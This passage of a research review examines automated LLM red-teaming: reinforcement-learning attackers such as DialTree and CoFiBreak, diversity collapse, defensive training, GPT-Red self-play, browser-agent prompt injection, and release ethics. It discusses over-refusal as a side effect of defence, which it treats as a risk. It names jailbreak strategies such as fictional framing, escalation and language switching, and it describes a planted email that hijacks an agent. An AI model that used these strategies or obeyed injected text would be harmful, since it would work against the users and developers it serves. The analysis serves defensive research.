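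In three training runs, this distance fell by 37–39%, while the success rate with one attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the drop in distance is because the attacks became longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the distance fell by 28–32%.

Tava (2026) looked for the cause in a second paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In one version of the experiment, the attacker trained against a fixed target, as in DialTree, and had lost half of its variety after 12 training updates. An attacker whose target was also learning had lost only 11% by that point. After 24 updates, both had lost nearly half. Training the target therefore delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

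From the first update, successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacker's outputs were overall, so rewarding them would make all its outputs more alike. Tava gives this as the most likely explanation but did not test it by changing the reward, and each version of the experiment ran only once.

The same experiment shows that measures of word overlap can miss attacks becoming more similar. The distance between embeddings roughly halved, while a measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value. The attacks shared few such sequences to begin with, and most of their wording continued to differ. But with both the fixed and the learning target, at least 80% of the attacks written during the last few updates began with the same four words.

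DialTree could therefore have a low Self-BLEU and still rely on only a few strategies. Its attacks are conversations, so they may not narrow in the same way as Tava's single messages. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used GRPO to train both single-message and multi-turn attackers and found that GRPO tended to reduce variety when the target trained too. Two recent techniques for keeping a model's outputs varied did not solve the problem.

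### Rewarding variety directly

If rewarding only success narrows an attacker's strategies, an obvious remedy is to reward variety too. Curiosity-driven red-teaming (2024) adds a reward for novelty, which encourages the attacker to move on from approaches that already work. But it doesn't give the attacker a particular goal. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier method's diversity scores therefore mix variety of topic with variety of attack. An attacker could score well by using the same attack on many topics, such as different films.

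OpenAI's 2024 method gives the attacker a goal and rewards it for attacks that differ from its earlier attempts. Before comparing two attacks, the method removes the part of their embeddings that represents the goal, so a change of topic doesn't count as a change of approach.

Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, uses quality-diversity search, which sorts attacks into categories and keeps the best one in each. Against the film chatbot, it could keep both the best attack that uses fiction and the best one that switches languages, even if the first worked far more often. However, people usually have to choose the categories in advance. QDRT, a 2025 method, applies the idea to reinforcement learning by training separate attackers for different strategies.

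Rewards for variety can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that gets an extra reward when its attacks differ from a set of reference attacks. The extra reward slightly lowered the attacker's success rate in the domain it trained on and raised it in others. However, training collapsed with some settings, including those that had worked best without the extra reward.

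*CoFiBreak* applies the idea to multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues first tested whether embeddings can distinguish strategies. In one comparison, pairs of attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average embedding similarity of 0.717. Changing the strategy lowered this only to 0.649, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.347. Without a correction for the goal, embedding similarity therefore reflects an attack's goal more than its strategy.

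They therefore reward two kinds of variety separately. For the first, a language model labels the strategies in each turn, and a dialogue earns more if it uses strategies that are rare in its group. If a dialogue uses only one strategy, and that strategy makes up a share *s* of the group's total, the reward is:

strategy reward = −ln(s)

A strategy with an 80% share receives a reward of 0.22, and one with a 20% share receives 1.61. The second reward compares embeddings after removing the goal from them. It is higher for dialogues that differ from others in the same group and from earlier ones, which discourages the attacker from reusing a template with small changes.

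A dialogue can earn either reward only if its attack scores above a set level of effectiveness. In a small test, lowering that level to zero raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut the single-attempt success rate from 66.7% to 41.3%.

CoFiBreak otherwise closely follows SEMA, which also writes all its messages in advance and uses the same reward for success. The table compares the two on HarmBench, with both attackers trained only against Llama-3.1-8B.

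| Measure | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 0.197 | 0.363 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | 70.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ten attempts | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, ten attempts | 23.3% | 35.2% |

The additional variety made almost no difference against the training target but helped considerably against the two unfamiliar models, which makes sense if different models have different weaknesses. Among the successful attacks, fictional framing was the most common strategy against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common against Claude Opus 4.6. On AdvBench, however, SEMA did better than CoFiBreak against GPT-5-mini, with 26.9% to 20%.

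DialTree has no reward of this kind, although its tree does give the attacker more alternatives to learn from.

### New compared with what?

Guo and colleagues read DialTree's dialogues and identified ten types of strategy. These include presenting a request as fiction, escalating gradually, mixing languages, and expressing disappointment to pressure a model that tends to be agreeable. They call a strategy "new" if it goes beyond those in the example dialogues from the cold start.

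That is a modest standard, because other researchers had already described several of these strategies. Crescendo used gradual escalation in 2024, and Guo and colleagues themselves mention that early research on single-message attacks used role-playing scenarios. At least some of the cold-start dialogues probably escalate too, since they are multi-turn attacks.

A strategy that is missing from those dialogues may still have come from the attacker's underlying language model rather than from reinforcement learning. In one of Tava's runs, hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, made up about 5% of the attacks before training and around 60% near the end. The attacker's instructions contained no strategies or examples, so the underlying model could already produce this framing, and training made it much more common.

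DialTree may have amplified existing strategies in the same way, rather than inventing new ones. This would still be useful to a developer, because someone has to find out which of the many kinds of attack a model can produce actually work. The list of ten types doesn't show whether DialTree amplified strategies or invented them, because it doesn't include how often each one appeared before and after training.

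Song and colleagues show how to run a stronger test. They counted strategies using a catalogue of nearly 400 entries that was not used in CoFiBreak's training. A language model labelled the successful dialogues turn by turn. They compared attackers after the same number of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare strategy. Against three recent commercial models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2 times as many different strategies as SEMA.

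A similar test of DialTree would apply one catalogue to four sets of dialogues:

- the cold-start examples
- new dialogues by the attacker after the cold start but before reinforcement learning
- dialogues by an attacker trained without a tree
- dialogues by the fully trained attacker.

The people or models labeling the dialogues shouldn't be told which set each one comes from. If a strategy appeared only in the last two sets, it probably came from reinforcement learning. If it appeared only in the last set, tree search probably helped.

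The second set would have to be large. A strategy that occurs in 1% of dialogues has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, but a 5% chance with a sample of 300.

Researchers can't use a fixed catalogue to identify a strategy that nobody has described before. To look for one, they would have to examine the successful dialogues that don't fit any entry and then search earlier work for similar attacks. Guo and colleagues don't report doing this, so their evidence shows that DialTree uses several recognisable strategies, but not that any of them is new to the field.

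### The data behind the attacker

The claim about curated data is also broader than the method supports. DialTree's main experiment uses all of the following:

| Material | Amount | Origin | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues | 397 | Written by a language model | Cold start |
| Goals from AdvBench | 240 | Written by people | Reinforcement learning |
| Goals from CatQA | 210 | Generated by a model | Reinforcement learning |
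| Goals from DangerousQA | 50 | Generated by a model | Reinforcement learning |
| Guardrail classifier | 1 | Trained to copy a larger guardrail | Reward |
| Topic classifier | 1 | Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Pruning |

Guo and colleagues produced the example dialogues by prompting Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model, to play both the attacker and the target, a procedure they took from MTSA. Each dialogue includes the attacker's reasoning as well as its messages. The model wrote the dialogues, but the researchers chose how to generate them and call the collection "curated" in their paper.

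The cold start is short, with two passes through the 397 dialogues in batches of 32, or about 25 updates of the attacker's weights. But DialTree depends on this stage to overcome the attacker's refusals, teach it the output format and give it some initial skill at attacking.

Other attackers use less outside data. SEMA and CoFiBreak start from examples that the attacker model generates itself. Tava's attacker had no cold start, only instructions that described an authorised safety evaluation. It still learned to jailbreak its target, although it wrote single messages and the target was a small model. A version of DialTree that started from self-generated dialogues would match the claim in its abstract more closely.

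The training goals involve more direct human work, since people wrote 48% of them. A goal describes a forbidden result but not how to obtain it, so it doesn't give the attacker a strategy, but it determines which kinds of harm the attacker practises on. In curiosity-driven methods, the search determines this instead, so they depend less on a list of goals but are harder to direct.

The two classifiers also rely on human judgement, though less visibly. The guardrail classifier's definition of harm comes from the larger guardrail, and the topic classifier comes from a project in which human workers built the training data with a language model.

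DialTree works without curated data only in the sense that no human-written attack dialogues or strategy templates guide its reinforcement-learning stage. By contrast, Crescendo follows an escalating pattern designed by researchers, and PsychJail's attacker chooses from a list of 40 tactics. To train DialTree on a new kind of harm, a developer would have to write or generate goals for it, but not examples of successful attacks.

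## What can defenders do with the attacks it finds?

Guo and colleagues leave defence to future work and report no experiments that use DialTree's attacks to make a model safer. Other researchers have used trained attackers this way. A developer can test a model with an attacker before release, train the model on successful attacks, or use those attacks to build a filter that checks whole conversations.

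### Testing a model before release

To test a new model, a developer can replay dialogues that worked on earlier models or have an attacker model conduct new ones. Replaying takes little compute and shows whether an old weakness has come back. But a saved dialogue can stop making sense when the new model replies differently. If the film chatbot no longer mentions the main character's home town, a saved follow-up about the town may fail for a reason unrelated to safety. An attacker that bases each message on the replies so far, as DialTree's does, avoids this problem.

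OpenAI describes both kinds of test in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which covers the model's risks and safeguards. It retested the model on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest internal attackers.

Tests like these can reveal a weakness more easily than rule one out. If an attacker failed on all 200 of DialTree's test goals, its true success rate on similar goals could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). Small improvements are also hard to detect. With 200 goals, a fall in the attack success rate from 10% to 5% between two versions of a model is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real change.

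A low success rate may also mean that the attacker is out of date. Feng and colleagues trained attackers against an older model. These attackers had little success against GPT-5.4 until the researchers retrained them on it. A developer who saw only the earlier results would have thought GPT-5.4 much safer than it was.

### Training on attacks that succeeded

*Not All Turns Matter*, the paper that introduced TRACE, also used TRACE's attacks to train a target, Qwen2.5-7B. TRACE already estimates which earlier turns a successful jailbreak depended on. The paper calls these latent-risk turns, and the final turn, which draws the harmful reply, the direct-harm turn. The researchers rewrote the target's replies differently for each type and trained the target to prefer the rewritten versions. A film chatbot trained this way might learn to discuss the main character without describing the last scene,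 and to decline when asked for the ending.

The table compares the result with two earlier defences, SafeMT and MUSE-D, by how often each attack succeeded. SafeMT comes from the paper that introduced ActorAttack, and MUSE-D from the paper that introduced MUSE-A, an attack based on Monte Carlo tree search. The averages are arithmetic means of the three columns. For the untrained target, the paper prints an average of 58.6%, which doesn't match its own figures.

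| Defensive training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 62.2% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 13.6% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 29.3% |
| TRACE, direct-harm turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| TRACE, both types of turn | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% |

Training on TRACE's attacks lowered the average attack success rate from 62% to 9%, and nearly all of the drop came from the direct-harm turns. The researchers credit the latent-risk turns with helping the target intervene early, but adding them changed the average by only 0.6 points. If the test used the paper's 159 HarmBench goals, as the percentages suggest, adding them stopped three more ActorAttack dialogues and one more TRACE dialogue, but let through one more from MUSE-A. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

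The training also helped against single-message attacks. On disguised harmful requests from the WildGuard test set, the attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 7.7%. With SafeMT, it rose to 41.8%, so training on one kind of attack can leave a model more vulnerable to another.

To check for side effects, the researchers tested the target's general abilities. Its score hardly changed on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fell from 86.5% to 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It rose from 34.2% to 35.6% on GPQA, which contains a few hundred difficult science questions.

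The researchers conclude that their method avoids unnecessary refusals, but these scores can't show that. A model could solve school mathematics problems and still refuse to explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A direct test would be to send the model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, before and after training, and count the refusals.

Developers can also train on attacks that others have collected. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) came with a public training set called XGuard-Train. A shared set saves developers from running an attacker themselves and lets researchers compare defences on the same data, but its attacks stay fixed as models and attackers change.

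### Why a defence may fail against the next attacker

The earlier defences in the table worked best against the attacks from their own papers. MUSE-D lowered MUSE-A's success rate by 88% but ActorAttack's by only 35% and TRACE's by 42%. The defence based on TRACE generalised better, although ActorAttack still succeeded about a third as often as before.

A defence can look much better than it is when the attacker mostly uses one strategy. Suppose an attacker uses fictional framing in 90% of its dialogues with the film chatbot and switches languages in the other 10%. Fictional framing works 60% of the time and language switching 50%, so the overall success rate is 59%. About 92% of the successful dialogues use fictional framing, so training on them mostly teaches the chatbot to resist that strategy. If fictional framing then works only 5% of the time, the same attacker's success rate falls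 to 9.5%. But an attacker that always switches languages would still succeed half the time.

A stricter test therefore retrains the attacker against the defended model or holds some attacks out of training. Wallace and colleagues held attacks out when they used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the best case.

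GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. It failed on only 0.05% of them, according to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red. The held-out sets used indirect injections and contained some mislabelled cases, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, publishing only the 0.05% figure would give a very incomplete picture of the model's security.

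### Training the attacker and the defender together

Training against a fixed attacker makes its current attacks less successful. A developer really wants a model that holds up against the best attack anyone can find:

min over targets ( max over attackers ( average success rate ) )

Nobody can calculate this minimum for a language model, but repeated training rounds move towards it. The attacker learns to beat the current target, the target learns to resist the new attacks, and the attacker then has to look for others. In the film example, the second round would expose language switching.

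Wallace and colleagues call their version self-play. Each round has six steps:

1. The program chooses a task, a goal for the attacker, and a defender from a group of different models.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
3. The program gives the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender encounters the attack and continues its task.
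5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A controlled experiment compared self-play with training a defender against attackers that did not learn. Self-play made the defender robust fastest and gave the best final result, even when the fixed attackers could refine their attacks by querying the defender. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another.

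Repeated rounds of training could cycle without progress if each model lost what it had learned earlier. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, including old ones. Attackers trained without a defender that was also learning did worse on unfamiliar models and more often settled on a few strategies.

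In early experiments with a single learning defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This fits Tava's finding that training the target delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. Wallace and colleagues found that a group of defenders with different strengths rewarded the attacker for looking for each one's particular weakness. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

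MTSA (multi-turn safety alignment) also uses several rounds of red-teaming to make a model safer. MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender by having them play against each other.

Self-play can also teach a defender to refuse too much. In GPT-Red's prompt-injection training, the defender has to finish its original task, so it gets no reward for refusing everything. But in the jailbreak training, the defender's reward rises as its reply gets further from the most harmful possible answer. A flat refusal scores well by that measure, so the training also needs ordinary requests that the model should answer. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and found the model's normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no refusal rates.

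It is also hard to say how much of GPT-5.6's improvement came from GPT-Red. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The two models differ in other ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for self-play than this comparison.

### How browser agents differ from chat

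Several months earlier, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a similar attacker, aimed at the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, which plants instructions in content the agent will read. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

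These attacks differ from DialTree's in several ways:

| | DialTree | Atlas attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | A third party |
| Form of the attack | Up to five messages, each written after the last reply | Text planted in an email, web page or document |
| What the attacker sees while preparing | The target's replies | The agent's reasoning and actions in a simulator |
| Success | A harmful reply | A harmful action |
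| Safe response | Declining or giving a safe answer | Ignoring the planted text and finishing the task |

In testing its own agent, OpenAI has three advantages over a researcher testing another company's chat model. First, a program can often check whether an agent sent an email, whereas DialTree relies on a classifier to judge replies. Second, excessive refusal is easier to notice in an agent, because it leaves the user's task undone. Third, OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders lack, so it may find weaknesses before they do.

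When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on the cases where the current one fails. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The company released one such update to all Atlas users in December 2025, but its account gives no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

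GPT-Red's training includes both multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human testers. But the attacks OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections, so that model's gains are weak evidence about conversational jailbreaks. Most researchers also couldn't train at this scale. GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, while DialTree's used eight graphics processors.

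### Filters that read the whole conversation

A developer can also put a separate filter, or guardrail, around a model instead of retraining it. Guo and colleagues tested three pairings of a target model with a guardrail, and adding the guardrail lowered DialTree's success rate by 4.5 to 21.5 percentage points.

How much a filter can detect depends on what it reads. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels:

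- A turn-level filter reads only the current exchange. It could catch a user who asks the film chatbot for the ending outright.
- A session-level filter reads the whole dialogue. It could notice that harmless questions about the main character keep moving towards the last scene.
- A cross-session filter links several dialogues. It could notice that someone has split one goal across separate chats.

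Li and colleagues conclude that filters limited to single turns are insufficient because of how multi-turn attacks are organised. A filter that checks the whole session could in principle be enough against DialTree, because the attacker doesn't branch during an attack and the company sees only one ordinary dialogue per attempt.

DialTree's successful dialogues could help train such a filter, which would also need harmless conversations on similar topics. The failed branches of a tree are unsuitable as harmless examples because the attacker wrote them with the same forbidden goal, and a filter trained that way would learn to ignore attacks until they worked. But pairs of branches with a shared opening could show at which turn a conversation became dangerous.

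Even a small error rate in a filter would affect many innocent users. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It would flag about 111 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. If ending every flagged conversation would disrupt too many users, the filter could instead send those conversations to a slower, more accurate check.

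Long conversations take more computation to filter. A filter that rereads the whole conversation after each turn processes 15 turns of text in a five-turn dialogue and 1,275 in a 50-turn one, unless it stores its earlier calculations. A good evaluation would therefore include long, harmless conversations, and would also retrain the attacker against the target and filter together, since a filter can overfit to old attacks just as a model can.

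### Should researchers release the attacker?

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that helps developers find weaknesses can also help other people exploit them, but they argue that the benefits of publishing substantially outweigh the risks. They write that developers need to know about weaknesses before someone exploits them, and that motivated adversaries would probably discover similar techniques anyway. They also say that they focus on the training method rather than on particular attacks.

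The argument about motivated adversaries applies less to people who couldn't build such a system themselves. Someone with a copy of DialTree's trained attacker could use it against many models without knowing how to train an attacker. Researchers can't recall a model after people have downloaded it, and some developers may lack the resources to retrain their models in response.

OpenAI has kept its attacker, GPT-Red, private. OpenAI says in the announcement that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries can't use the attacker's malicious capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to release. Keeping it private limits misuse but also prevents outside researchers from checking OpenAI's results with the same attacker.

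Guo and colleagues make conflicting statements about access. In their ethics statement, they plan to give trained attackers, code and data to verified researchers on request. Applicants would send their affiliation and a research proposal, and agree to use the material only for defence and not pass it on. The authors would assess the requests themselves. But in their reproducibility statement, they promise to release the code, including the tree search and training scripts, on publication and to make the 397 example dialogues available, so only the trained attackers are clearly limited to vetted researchers.

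It is unclear which plan Guo and colleagues followed. A March 2026 copy of the paper's page on the first author's website shows that it was published at ICLR 2026, but the page's text has no mention of code, data or a model to download.

Withholding DialTree's code would probably do little to prevent misuse, because the paper already describes the method and its settings in detail. The code for TRACE is public, as are the code, models and data for X-Teaming. Releasing DialTree's code would also let other researchers check details of the method, such as whether training resets the reference attacker at every iteration. The case for vetting recipients is stronger for the trained attacker, because an adversary with a copy could skip the training.
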